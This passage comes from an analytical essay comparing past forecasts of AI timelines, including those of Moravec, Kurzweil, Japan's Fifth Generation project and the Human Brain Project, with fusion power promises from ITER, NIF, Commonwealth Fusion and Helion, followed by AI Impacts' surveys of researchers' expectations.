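| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |

The groups are small (only six futurists and six "others" made predictions after 2000), but their predictions differ. Every group except the last still favours a date 10 to 25 years off. The same groups also still disagree widely within themselves, with experts writing at about the same time giving dates fifty years apart, so at most one of two such forecasts can be close.

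The resemblance between failed predictions and the rest is weaker evidence than it seems. Only predictions whose dates had passed by 2012 could have been counted as failures, which excludes nearly all the long-range ones. If people predict every year that human-level AI is twenty years away, the predictions made twenty years before it arrives will be right, even though they look the same as the ones that failed.

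The table doesn't show that the AGI researchers knew more, either. People who choose to work on AGI probably thought it was close before they started. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) suggests that this kind of selection makes median dates about two decades too early. Correcting for it, which seemed sensible at the time, would move the AGI researchers' date from 2033 to 2053. The Metaculus crowd now expects a general AI system in 2030. If the crowd is about right, the correction would have made a good forecast much worse.

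Armstrong and Sotala also doubted AGI forecasts because experts predict well when they get quick feedback, and people forecasting AGI get none. The spreadsheet error doesn't affect this argument. They distinguished progress that comes from more work and money ("grind"), which people can forecast tolerably well, from progress that needs an unexpected idea ("insight"). Their example of an insight whose timing nobody could predict was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers.

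### Forecasts from computing power

Some forecasters predicted when human-level AI would arrive by estimating how much computation the brain performs and extending the trend in computer speed until it reached that level. Muehlhauser found only three individual predictions of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992, and all three used this kind of extrapolation. Two were by the roboticist Hans Moravec.

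In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec estimated that matching the human brain would take about ten trillion operations a second. He scaled up from the retina, whose function engineers understood well enough to imitate. He expected a supercomputer to reach that speed by 2010 and a personal computer by 2030. Both dates were too late, as supercomputers passed his figure in the early 2000s and a graphics card costing less than $1,000 did so around 2017.

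Neither machine was intelligent. Moravec had estimated the computation needed to run a mind, but a neural network also has to learn, and training a large one takes far more computation than running it for a second or a day. He also expected robots to progress from the abilities of a lizard to those of a person. Instead, AI learned to write essays and prove theorems while household robots still had difficulty doing laundry.

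Ray Kurzweil has long predicted that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029, which is close to the Metaculus estimate for general AI. His hardware forecast did worse. In 1999 he estimated that the brain performs 20 million billion calculations a second and expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power by about 2020, but at standard precision it bought several hundred times less. His estimate for the brain was also 2,000 times Moravec's. If computers double in speed every eighteen months, that difference moves the predicted date by about sixteen years, so the method was less precise than the graphs suggested.

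DeepMind's Shane Legg drew on Kurzweil's argument about exponential growth in computing and data. In 2011 he gave human-level AI a 10% chance by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. He still gave 2028 in 2025, and keeping a date for fourteen years is unusual in this field. But the 2025 forecast was only for his "minimal AGI", which may not match his 2011 definition of human-level AI.

These forecasts look better than the founders'. In AI Impacts' data on predictions made before 2000, the median predicted date was 1988 for the seven AI researchers and 2031 for the eight futurists, partly because the researchers mostly wrote earlier. But the futurists also correctly saw hardware as a major obstacle, whereas the Dartmouth group had thought it was not. The neural networks that eventually worked needed computers millions of times faster than those of the 1950s.

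Armstrong and Sotala objected that computing power can be used to predict a date only if researchers need no new ideas, and they did need several. Cheap computing may have made those ideas easier to find by letting researchers try far more of them. Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg may also have been a bit lucky, since some of the 95 predictions, spread over more than a century, were bound to fall near the 2020s.

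### Japan's Fifth Generation project

By the early 1980s, few experts talked about human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. Money went to expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules to a narrow task. One such program configured customers' computer orders at the Digital Equipment Corporation and was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. Muehlhauser therefore thinks the 1980s boom was mainly about useful narrow software. The state programmes of that decade are good evidence of how ten-year technical plans turn out, though poor evidence about AGI forecasts.

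Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched the Fifth Generation Computer Project in 1982, after a planning study that began in 1979, and set up an institute, ICOT, to run it. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, puts the cost at ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, and the core staff at around 100 young engineers. Several hundred more worked at companies under contract.

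The official goal was new computer technology for "knowledge information processing". Shapiro recalls in *Report* (1992) that the planners wanted integrated hardware and software for the major applications of the 1990s. They also wanted to refute the accusation that Japan only exploited imported knowledge. In *The FGCS Project and Machine Translation Systems* (1987), Kazuhiro Fuchi, who led the research, named high-level machine translation as a typical application.

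The technical bet was on logic programming, in which the programmer writes down facts and rules and the computer works out what follows, instead of carrying out steps the programmer has spelled out. Given the facts that Mei is Kenji's mother and Kenji is Yuki's father, and the rule that a parent's mother is a grandmother, the computer can work out that Mei is Yuki's grandmother. Each such step is one logical inference. A hard question may require millions of inferences, and since several rules often apply at once, many processors can work through different ones at the same time.

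Some branches end immediately and others run for a long time, so half the processors can end up idle. ICOT had to build machines, a language and an operating system that kept moving work to whichever processors were free.

The project did this in three stages. The engineers first built machines that made inferences one at a time, then built parallel ones, and finally worked on software and applications. They planned each stage in detail only at the end of the previous one, and the budget depended on results. This was a sensible way to run a ten-year project, and far more flexible than a single schedule fixed in 1982.

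The Fifth Generation researchers built much of what they had promised. ICOT's *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project* lists a parallel logic language called KL1, an operating system called PIMOS and parallel inference machines with about 1,000 processors in total. IPSJ Computer Museum's *Start of the 5th Generation Computer Project for Knowledge-Based Information Processing* lists five models of these machines, the largest with 512 processors. Programs ran dozens to hundreds of times faster than on a single processor. The demonstrations included a theorem prover, a legal reasoning system and work on genetic data.

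Assessments of these results conflict. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, called the project "an outstanding success" and judged all its main hypotheses sound. Asia Business Daily's *1980s Japan 5th Generation Computer Project* calls it a disastrous failure because customers at home and abroad ignored the machines even when the ministry gave the software away. Wolfgang Bibel was hardly neutral. By his own account, he had shared Fuchi's vision since 1979, and he gave an invited lecture at the project's first conference. But the assessments could also differ because the goal, "technology oriented toward knowledge information processing", was loose enough to be judged by either working prototypes or sales.

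It is fairer to judge the project by its planners' own aim of serving the major applications of the 1990s. It failed to do so, because those applications, such as office software, databases and the web, ran on ordinary computers.

Ordinary chips won partly because of the economics of specialised hardware. The National Academies' *The Technical Challenges* reported that the number of inferences computers could make per second was doubling every one to two years. At that rate, a purpose-built logic machine five times as fast as a general one would lose its lead in two to five years. Intel and its rivals could pay for a new design every couple of years because they sold chips by the million, while ICOT had no mass market to fund its next model. ICOT's engineers later moved KL1 to standard Unix machines.

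The other reason was that the main bottleneck was knowledge rather than speed of inference, so even a thousand processors could not remove it. A logic machine can use only the facts and rules that someone has written down, and understanding ordinary language takes more of them than anyone could write. Michie had made the point in 1973 with two sentences in which councilmen refuse some women a permit for a demonstration, one because "they" feared violence and the other because "they" advocated revolution. Working out that "they" means the councilmen in the first sentence and the women in the second takes knowledge of social and political life.

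The Fifth Generation project mostly met its schedule, but its method failed. Another ten years of logic machines would not have produced good translation, which came from neural networks trained on huge amounts of text. The project was right about parallel computing, since today's AI runs on chips that do thousands of calculations at once, but those chips descend from graphics cards that companies developed for video games.

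### Strategic Computing and the robot vehicle

The United States responded with a research consortium of private companies and with Strategic Computing, a programme run by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. Strategic Computing cost about $1 billion between 1983 and 1993. DARPA tied the research to military applications, including an assistant for fighter pilots and a self-driving vehicle.

The vehicle was scheduled to demonstrate that it could follow a road, then avoid obstacles, then cross open country, with harder conditions each time. These were good milestones because anyone watching could see whether the vehicle had stayed on the road. In May 1985 it followed about a kilometre of road at walking pace, and by 1987 it could reach about 20 kilometres an hour. But shadows and changes in light caused errors in its vision software, and cross-country driving stayed slow and unreliable.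 DARPA ended the demonstrations in the late 1980s.

Driverless vehicles arrived well behind schedule. In DARPA's first driverless desert race, in 2004, the best entry covered less than 12 kilometres of a roughly 240-kilometre course. The following year, five vehicles finished a course of over 200 kilometres. The prediction was wrong mainly about the date, although the later vehicles also relied on better sensors and on software that learned from examples. Because DARPA had set clear milestones, where ICOT had only a broad goal, it was obvious within about five years that the schedule was wrong, and the agency could spend the money on something else.

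### A simulated human brain in ten years

In 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram told a conference in Oxford that his field could build a detailed computer simulation of a human brain in ten years. In 2013 the European Union chose his proposal for the Human Brain Project, with a planned budget of about €1.2 billion over a decade.

Hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter in 2014 criticising the project's narrow scientific approach and its management. Markram lost control of it the next year, and his successors refocused it on shared tools for brain research. The project had cost about €600 million by the time it ended in 2023. It produced detailed brain atlases, a computing platform for neuroscientists and two large machines with brain-inspired circuits, but no simulated human brain. Markram's group at Lausanne published a simulation of a tiny piece of rat cortex in 2015, with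 about 31,000 neurons. A human brain has 86 billion, nearly three million times as many.

This case casts doubt on the idea that grind, or progress through hard work alone, is easy to forecast. Armstrong and Sotala thought that copying a brain into a computer was one of the few routes to AI for which anyone had made a convincing case that hard work would be enough. But the work needed data that nobody had, above all on which neurons connect to which, and faster computers could not supply it. The goal was also badly defined, since Markram had no agreed test for whether a simulation behaved like a brain or merely contained the right number of cells. Even a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, did not appear until 2024, five years after his deadline for simulating a human brain.

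## Fusion power: fifty years of dated promises

Fusion researchers have been missing their predicted dates for about as long as AI researchers have. But a fusion power plant, unlike a simulated brain, is easy to recognise, because it has to sell more electricity than it uses. Fusion also depends on large machines and new materials, and Kott and Perconti found that forecasts in those areas were less accurate than forecasts in information technology.

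Fusion, the process that powers the sun, joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones and releases energy. In theory, 60 kg of fuel could release as much energy as 250,000 tonnes of petrol (Feore, 2026, *Brussels bets on fusion power in race for potential €2 trillion global*). The easiest fuel to use is a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. When their nuclei fuse, they produce helium and a fast neutron, which carries about 80% of the energy.

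Nuclei repel each other, so they fuse in useful numbers only at around 100 million degrees Celsius. At that temperature the fuel is a plasma, a gas whose electrons have separated from the nuclei. Most researchers hold the plasma in place with magnets, usually in a doughnut-shaped machine called a tokamak. Others crush a pellet of fuel so quickly that it fuses before it flies apart.

### From breakeven to a power plant

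Physicists measure progress by the fusion gain, Q, the fusion energy released divided by the energy put into the fuel. Scientific breakeven is Q = 1, which no tokamak has reached. The closest was the Joint European Torus in England, which in 1997 produced 16 megawatts (MW) of fusion power from 24 MW of heating, a Q of about 0.67.

Even a Q well above 1 can leave a plant using more electricity than it makes. Imagine a plant that puts 50 MW of heat into its plasma. Half the electricity its heaters draw reaches the plasma, so they use 100 MW. All the heat, including the 50 MW that went in, ends up in a steam system that turns 40% of it into electricity. The plant therefore generates 0.4 × 50 × (Q + 1) megawatts:

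| Q | Total heat (MW) | Electricity generated (MW) | Balance after heating the plasma (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 40 | −60 |
| 4 | 250 | 100 | 0 |
| 10 | 550 | 220 | +120 |
| 25 | 1,300 | 520 | +420 |

This plant breaks even on electricity at Q = 4 only if its refrigerators, pumps and control systems use no electricity. If they use 40 MW, the plant sells 80 of the 220 MW it generates at Q = 10, and 380 of the 520 MW it generates at Q = 25.

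It also needs tritium as fuel. Tritium barely exists in nature, and half of any stock decays in about 12 years. A plant with 1,000 MW of fusion power, enough for roughly 400 MW of electricity, would burn about 56 kg in a year of continuous running. The world's civilian stock is perhaps 25 to 30 kg, mostly a by-product of Canadian-designed fission reactors.

Each plant would therefore have to breed its own tritium. Engineers plan to surround the plasma with a blanket containing lithium, which splits into tritium and helium when it absorbs a neutron. This leaves little room for loss, because each fusion reaction burns one tritium nucleus and releases only one neutron, and some neutrons escape or are absorbed by the steel. Designers therefore add beryllium or lead, which can release two neutrons when hit by a fast one. By calculation, the plant would then breed perhaps 5 to 15% more tritium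 than it burns. So far, tritium breeding has worked only in laboratory conditions, according to TechSpot's *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* (2026).

The neutrons also damage the machine by knocking atoms in the steel out of place and creating helium inside the metal, which makes it brittle. In a power plant, a typical atom in the inner wall might be displaced ten or more times a year. Researchers have tested steels in fission reactors, but fission neutrons have much less energy and create less helium. Spain is building a facility called IFMIF-DONES to imitate fusion neutrons more closely, but it won't operate until the 2030s.

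Finally, a plant has to run most of the time. Mohamed Abdou, an engineer at UCLA, told reporters that a failure in the plasma chamber could shut a plant down for months of repairs. Since most of a fusion plant's cost is construction, electricity from a plant that runs 30% of the time would cost roughly three times as much as electricity from one that runs 90% of the time.

### The 1976 plan and the missing money

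In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted at a United Nations conference that people would learn to control fusion within two decades. In 1976, a year after his deadline, the US Energy Research and Development Administration published a more careful promise. Its planners gave several dates for a demonstration power plant, each tied to a budget:

| Funding | Demonstration plant |
|---|---|
| Maximum effective effort | 1990 |
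| Accelerated | 1993 |
| Aggressive | 1998 |
| Moderate | 2005 |
| Held at about the existing level | Possibly never |

Congress at first seemed to choose one of the faster paths. A 1980 law set the goal of a demonstration plant around the turn of the century and called for a much larger budget. But oil prices fell, the Reagan administration wanted private industry to pay for demonstrations, and most of the money never came. Between 1984 and 1997, US spending on magnetic fusion fell by about two-thirds after inflation, to below the level at which the planners thought a plant might never be built.

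Fusion researchers often cite this plan to explain why they are late, and they have a point. The plan's 1990 date for a plant depended on funding, so the lack of a plant by then doesn't prove the planners wrong.

However, lack of money can't explain why well-funded machines also fell short. Princeton's Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor ran from 1982 to 1997, and its designers had hoped for breakeven. In its best experiment, in 1994, it produced 10.7 MW of fusion power at a Q of about 0.3. In the early 1980s, physicists learned that a tokamak's plasma holds its heat less well the harder they heat it. The planners of 1976 did not know about this problem, so they could not have budgeted for it. German researchers found a partial remedy in 1982.

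Europe, Japan and the Soviet Union also ran large programmes, and none of them built a demonstration plant either. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because their budgets were limited too and they all relied on much the same physics.

With the 1976 budget, the United States could probably have built a much larger tokamak by about 2000. It would have run into the problems with tritium and materials a generation earlier, but probably would not have solved them by 2005. Underfunding is a good explanation for part of the delay, perhaps most of it, but it does not make the planners' dates credible. The two largest fusion projects since then got most of their money, so they are a better test of planners' dates.

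### ITER

ITER is a giant tokamak under construction in southern France, with more than 30 countries paying for it. It should produce 500 MW of fusion power from 50 MW of heating, a Q of 10, but it will not generate electricity. When the members signed the agreement in 2006, they expected to start the machine in 2016. They have since revised the schedule several times, most importantly in 2016 and 2024:

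| Milestone | 2006 schedule | 2016 schedule | 2024 schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| First operation | 2016 | 2025 | 2034 |
| Deuterium-tritium fusion | Early 2020s | 2035 | 2039 |

ITER's planned start was ten years away in 2006, nine years away in 2016 and ten years away again in 2024. But comparing start dates exaggerates the delay. ITER (2024) describes the start once planned for 2025 as a brief, low-energy test of little scientific value. Under the new plan, a more complete machine will start in 2034 and begin 27 months of substantive research.

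ITER's planned dates for deuterium-tritium fusion are a fairer comparison. They slipped by four years between 2016 and 2024, or half a year per year. If the date kept slipping at that rate, ITER would not burn tritium until 2054, three years after a 25-year roadmap starting now would end.

That is only a crude extrapolation, and the latest news is better. In July 2026, engineers installed the sixth of the plasma chamber's nine sections, almost six months ahead of the new schedule (World Nuclear News, *In pictures*, 2026). They lowered the seventh into place in November and expect to install the last two by mid-2027 (Voltgrid News, *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift*, 2026).

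Other problems contributed more to the delay than a shortage of money did. In a presentation, ITER (2025) blamed late deliveries, poor quality, issues with the regulator, Covid and "unrealistic plans". Its director general, Pietro Barabaschi, also called the planning "too optimistic", according to Science|Business' *ITER fusion project confirms more delays and €5B cost overrun*. Some parts arrived with defects that engineers had to repair before continuing. The partners originally expected construction to cost about €5 billion. By 2025, the European Court of Auditors put Europe's contribution alone at €25.8 billion, Feore reports.

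### The National Ignition Facility

The National Ignition Facility in California uses 192 laser beams to crush a fuel capsule smaller than a pea. The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which runs it mainly for nuclear weapons research, planned to achieve ignition by the end of September 2012. Ignition means that fusion heats the fuel enough to keep the reaction spreading, and the laboratory's test for it was whether a capsule released more energy than the lasers delivered. Computer simulations had predicted success, but the real capsules compressed unevenly and the laboratory missed its deadline.

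On 5 December 2022, ten years late, the lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules (MJ) to the target and fusion released 3.15 MJ, a gain of about 1.5. By April 2025 the laboratory had raised the record yield to 8.6 MJ from 2.08 MJ of laser energy, a gain of just over 4. The yield had nearly tripled in 28 months, which shows that a project can still make progress after missing its deadline.

But the 2022 shot fell far short of producing net electricity. Livermore estimated that the lasers drew about 300 MJ from the grid, while TechSpot gives 422 MJ, which appears to be the capacity of the facility's energy storage. By either figure, the fusion energy released was about 1% of the electricity used. With lasers this inefficient and a steam system that converts 40% of the heat to electricity, a plant would need a gain of about 360 to break even.

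Modern lasers could be far more efficient. If 15% of the electricity reached the target, the required gain would fall to about 17. A plant would also have to fire perhaps ten times a second, or 864,000 times a day, using a cheap and nearly perfect capsule each time. The existing facility fires about once a day.

### Commonwealth Fusion's SPARC and ARC

Private companies now promise the earliest dates. Commonwealth Fusion Systems spun out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2018. It has raised $4 billion, about 30% of all the money the fusion industry has raised, according to World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion* (2026). The company is building a tokamak called SPARC in Massachusetts to demonstrate a high Q, and plans a 400 MW power plant called ARC in Virginia.

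The company's main advantage is its magnets, which it makes from newer superconductors that still work in very strong magnetic fields. Fusion power per cubic metre rises with the fourth power of the field if the plasma pressure rises with its square. SPARC's field is 12.2 tesla, 2.3 times ITER's 5.3 tesla, so SPARC could in principle produce about 28 times as much power per cubic metre. It can therefore be much smaller than ITER, which makes it faster to build.

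When Commonwealth was founded, outside physicists worried most about whether anyone could build such magnets. The company demonstrated a large one in 2021, roughly on schedule. Shankland (2026), in *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy*, reports that it has now tested 13 of the main production magnets and that its engineers found them practically identical.

SPARC is about two years behind a seven-year schedule, a much better record than ITER's. In 2021 Commonwealth promised net fusion energy by 2025. By February 2026 it expected to start the machine in 2027 (Fortune, 2026). In August its chief executive called SPARC "about 80% complete" (Trabish, 2026, *Commonwealth Fusion Systems aims to complete demonstration reactor with $1B funding round*).

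SPARC will probably exceed Q = 1 by the end of the decade. Its designers aim for a Q above 10, so it could fall far short of that and still break even. Shankland works for Commonwealth and is hardly neutral, but SPARC relies on decades of measurements from other tokamaks. It can also reach breakeven either by running the magnets at full strength with a less demanding plasma or by using a weaker field with a plasma that holds its heat better.

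ARC's date is less credible. Commonwealth promised power in the early 2030s before SPARC slipped and hasn't changed that date, so it now has about two years less to learn from SPARC. *Less Than 10 Years?* (August, 2026) describes the company's application to connect 400 MW to the grid, and in June the company announced five peer-reviewed papers on ARC's physics (Commonwealth Fusion Systems, 2026). We learn little about the engineering from either. SPARC will run in short pulses and won't breed tritium, so ARC will have to breed it for the first time while also running for long periods and surviving far more neutrons.

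Commonwealth plans to address some of these problems by surrounding ARC's plasma with molten salt containing lithium, which would breed tritium and carry away heat. It also plans to replace the inner vessel regularly instead of waiting for a material that lasts for decades. That is a sensible way to handle the materials problem, but every replacement takes the plant offline, and nobody has tried it on a working reactor.

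Outside experts expect slower progress. Alain Bécoulet, ITER's chief scientist, thinks experimental machines will produce substantial fusion power within a decade, but perhaps for no more than 20 seconds at a time. Steven Cowley, director of the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, is "confident" that a pilot plant could produce net electricity by the late 2030s. He expects about ten more years of testing, then a commercial reactor around mid-century, TechSpot reports.

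Both men lead public laboratories whose projects have been slow, so they may underestimate what a company can do. But Cowley is reasonable to allow ten years of testing to find out which parts break. If ARC starts in 2032 but runs only a third of the time for its first few years, Commonwealth could say it had kept its promise, and Cowley could still be right about commercial power.

### Helion's contract with Microsoft

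Helion, a Washington State company backed by Sam Altman, made the most aggressive promise. In 2023 it agreed to open a plant by 2028 and supply Microsoft with 50 MW by 2029, or face financial penalties, according to Scientific American's *Helion Energy wants to build fusion power on a start-up timeline*. Experts doubted the date from the start, as MIT Climate's *This startup says its first fusion plant is five years away* (2023) reported.

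Unlike a tokamak, Helion's machine forms two rings of plasma, fires them at each other and squeezes the merged plasma with magnets. If enough fuel fuses, the plasma expands and pushes back against the magnetic field. This drives a current in the surrounding coils, so the machine needs no steam turbine. It stores the electricity in capacitors and uses it for the next pulse.

Recovering electricity directly could greatly reduce the amount of fusion needed. Helion's latest prototype, Polaris, can store 50 MJ for each pulse. If a machine recovers 95% of this energy without any fusion, it loses 2.5 MJ, so fusion has to return more than 2.5 MJ as electricity. If it recovers 80%, it loses 10 MJ and needs four times as much from fusion. According to *Science of Nuclear Fusion* (2026), very efficient conversion in both directions could possibly solve the fusion problem, but only if the machine achieves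 fusion conditions, and the technical challenges are steep.

Helion has missed its earlier dates. In 2015 its chief executive, David Kirtley, thought it could reach scientific breakeven within three years. The company later said it had expected to raise money faster. It has since raised about $1.5 billion, but it also missed a goal it set in 2021, which was for Polaris to demonstrate net electricity as soon as 2024.

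Helion now wants Polaris only to demonstrate "electricity from fusion", meaning that some fusion energy ended up in the capacitors. In its *Frequently asked questions* (2026), the company says that "net electricity" was poorly defined and caused confusion. People do draw the boundary around a machine in different places, but Helion could have specified one and kept the goal. The new goal is much easier, because a machine could meet it while losing most of the electricity it used.

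Helion's promise for Orion, its plant for Microsoft, has also become vaguer. The company removed a statement from its website that Orion would begin producing electricity by 2028 (Neuhauser, 2026, *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy*). It now promises "initial operations" in 2028 without defining them. An executive said that full power would not come before 2029 or 2030. The original deal allowed a year to build up to 50 MW, so the delay so far is at most about a year.

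Much of the physics is also disputed. John Slough, whose research led to Helion but who has since split with the company, argues that firing plasmas together so fast makes them unstable. He expects them to lose their magnetic field before enough fusion happens. Kirtley replies that Slough relies on outdated one-dimensional models and that each pulse ends before many of the instabilities can grow.

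Researchers also dispute whether Helion can keep the electrons in its fuel cooler than the nuclei. The company eventually wants to use deuterium and helium-3, a fuel that releases most of its energy as charged particles, which can push on a magnetic field, rather than as neutrons. The nuclei must reach at least 200 million degrees, but the electrons don't have to, so Helion hopes to save energy by keeping them cooler. Karl Lackner, of the Max Planck Institute for Plasma Physics, and his colleagues calculate that collisions between nuclei and electrons make this much harder than Helion's analysis suggests. The French physicist Timothée Nicolas told Neuhauser that some of the company's assumptions seem "wrong by orders of magnitude".

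Helion accepts that the electrons will warm up but says its machine can produce fusion and recover the energy first. Whether it can depends on how long the nuclei stay hotter than the electrons compared with how long a pulse lasts. Measurements from Polaris could largely settle this, but Helion publishes very little of its data. Troy Carter, who directs fusion research at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, says this makes it hard to assess where the company is headed.

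Helion's Polaris has reached 150 million degrees and produced fusion with deuterium and tritium, and Washington State has licensed the company's Orion to handle radioactive material (Łysoń, 2026, *Fuzja jądrowa to już nie przyszłość. Energia gwiazd dostała pozwolenia i działkę*). But the first item on Helion's May 2026 list of remaining risks is still demonstrating electricity from fusion. Since Helion has not yet done this in a prototype, it is very unlikely to be selling 50 MW three years later.

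### Government dates

Governments have also set new dates, some earlier than their old ones. The US Energy Department's roadmap of October 2025 aims for commercial fusion power in the mid-2030s. An official report in 2021 had set a target of 2040 for a pilot plant, a more modest goal. The American date has therefore moved at least five years closer, although it is still more than 30 years later than the 1980 law intended.

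Private investment explains much of this change. Carter, whose report set the 2040 target, now considers a pilot plant in the 2030s feasible, though he says no company can build one alone. Scientific American reports that in April 2026 the department announced $135 million for the hardest technical barriers. Commonwealth raised more than seven times as much in one funding round this summer, but its investors have less reason to pay for materials tests that would help every company.

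China has changed which fusion machine it plans to build first. In 2017 its scientists planned to start building a large test reactor, CFETR, in about 2021, finish it by 2035 and move to a commercial demonstration plant by 2050. By 2025 they had not started CFETR and had instead begun assembling a smaller tokamak, BEST, in Hefei. They aim to finish BEST in 2027 and use it to demonstrate some electricity generation around 2030. Construction of CFETR is thus at least four years behind schedule, but the target date for generating some electricity is now earlier.

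In January 1958 John Cockcroft, who ran Britain's nuclear research laboratory, said he was 90% certain that a machine called ZETA had produced fusion in a hot plasma. The researchers had to withdraw the claim within months. The current British programme, STEP, has aimed since 2019 to have a prototype plant running in Nottinghamshire by 2040. The date has not slipped, but STEP is still mostly a design project, and delays usually appear once construction begins.

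On 2 December 2026 the European Commission published its first fusion strategy, which includes plans for two test facilities. The Commission wants rules, finance and supply chains in place by 2034 so that companies can build plants. Feore notes that this is not a target for generating electricity, though The Brussels Times' *EU unveils fusion energy roadmap, pledging power plants and pilot facilities* (2026) announced the strategy with a headline about power plants by 2034.

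The main current promises compare with earlier ones as follows:

| Project | Earlier promise | Current promise | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPARC | Net fusion energy by 2025 | Start of operation in 2027 | At least 2 years later |
| ARC | Grid power in the early 2030s | The same | None announced |
| Polaris | Net electricity as soon as 2024 | Some electricity from fusion | Goal weakened, still unmet |
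| Orion | Electricity by 2028, 50 MW by 2029 | "Initial operations" in 2028, full power in 2029 or 2030 | Up to a year later, and vaguer |
| United States | Pilot plant by 2040 | Commercial power in the mid-2030s | At least 5 years earlier |
| China's CFETR | Start of construction in about 2021 | Smaller BEST machine first, in 2027 | At least 4 years later |
| Britain's STEP | Prototype plant by 2040 | The same | None announced |

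### How far fusion could spread by 2051

A working plant would not quickly change the world's energy supply. Fission is the best comparison because its plants are also large, complicated and radioactive. The first fission reactor to supply a power grid started in the Soviet Union in 1954, and the world's total capacity then grew as follows, in gigawatts (GW, or thousands of megawatts):

| Year | Years after the first plant | World fission capacity |
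|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 6 | About 1 GW |
| 1970 | 16 | About 18 GW |
| 1980 | 26 | About 133 GW |
| 1990 | 36 | About 318 GW |

If the first commercial fusion plant opens in 2035 and fusion then spreads as fast as fission did, the world will have about 18 GW of fusion capacity in 2051. Running 90% of the time, these plants would generate about 140 terawatt-hours a year, less than half a percent of the roughly 31,000 terawatt-hours the world generates now. If the first plant opens in 2045, which is closer to Cowley's view, there will be about 1 GW in 2051. Even if Helion met its 2028 date, the same growth would produce roughly 100 GW by then, enough to generate about 2.5% of today's electricity.

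Fusion could spread faster than this. Data centre companies are already signing contracts for plants that haven't been built, and fission never had customers this eager. Helion wants to build its generators in factories, which would let it improve them with each batch. Fusion can't melt down, so US regulators plan to treat it more like a particle accelerator than a fission reactor. Advanced AI might also speed up the design work, though it wouldn't shorten physical tests such as a two-year test of steel.

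France shows how fast a determined government can build reactors. It decided in 1974 to expand nuclear power massively, and by 1990 reactors supplied about three-quarters of its electricity. China could perhaps do something similar with fusion, but France started twenty years after the first fission plant, with an American reactor design already in commercial use.

Fission also had advantages that fusion lacks. Navies had paid to develop compact reactors for submarines, and a new reactor could start with uranium from a mine. A new deuterium-tritium plant would need a starting stock of tritium, perhaps several kilograms, before it could breed its own. A 1,000 MW plant that bred 5% more tritium than it burned would produce a surplus of about 2.8 kg in a year of continuous running, so it would need almost two years to supply 5 kg for the next plant. This delay would slow the first few years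 of growth more than the later ones.

Cost could be a bigger obstacle. Shon Hiatt, a business professor at the University of Southern California, told E&E News that fusion companies are still decades away from competing with conventional plants at scale without government support. Fusion will also have to compete with solar panels and batteries, which are already cheap and getting cheaper. Supplying a tenth of the world's current electricity would take about 390 GW of fusion plants running 90% of the time. Fission has roughly that much capacity now, more than seventy years after its first plant.

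## Expert surveys and forecasting tournaments on AI

Fusion developers have mostly promised results too early, as the founders of AI did. But since about 2022, AI forecasters have mostly underestimated the speed of progress. Many of their forecasts are also easier to score than the earlier predictions, because they gave probabilities for precisely worded outcomes.

### What AI researchers expected

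AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024. It wrote to people who had published at leading AI conferences and kept its questions almost identical, so the answers can be compared over time.

The main question was about "high-level machine intelligence", which will exist when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is a higher bar than AGI, since it includes physical work and sets a condition on cost. The first three surveys produced these dates:

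| Survey | Respondents | Year with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 |

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that the forecast date moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022. A separate survey in 2019 also gave 2060, according to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). Respondents to that survey who had also answered in 2016 moved their forecast from 2062 to 2076, though there were too few of them for the change to be statistically significant.

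The forecast date then moved 13 years earlier in 14 months. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the two surveys, which probably explains most of the change, though AI Impacts also widened its sample from two publication venues to six. GPT-3 had come out in 2020, but the 2022 answers hardly reflect it, so researchers seem to have reacted to products they could use rather than to the trend that led to them.

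About 15% of the roughly 20,000 people AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part in its survey. AI Impacts paid respondents and kept the invitation vague to avoid attracting only people with strong opinions. According to its *FAQ*, people who had been undergraduates in Asia were less likely to reply and expected human-level machines sooner, so the forecast date would probably have been slightly earlier with a perfectly representative sample.

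The wording of the question matters far more. AI Impacts asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task, and others when all occupations would be fully automatable. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close together, but in 2023 they were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap to the economic deployment that full automation also requires, but AI Impacts told both groups to consider feasibility, not adoption. Perhaps people think of more obstacles when they picture a surgeon at work than when they read "every task".

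Even rewording a question without changing its substance affects the answer. In 2016, researchers asked for the year by which high-level machine intelligence had a 50% chance of existing typically gave one 40 years away, while those asked for the probability that it would exist within 40 years typically said 30%.

The published dates also depend on how analysts combine the answers. Each respondent gives three points, such as the years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. The analysts fit a smooth curve to each person's points and then average the curves. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps require judgement. The average curve reaches 50% in 2047, so that year is a rough indication of researchers' views, and AI Impacts itself sees little reason to think such forecasts are highly reliable.

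### Famous open problems in mathematics

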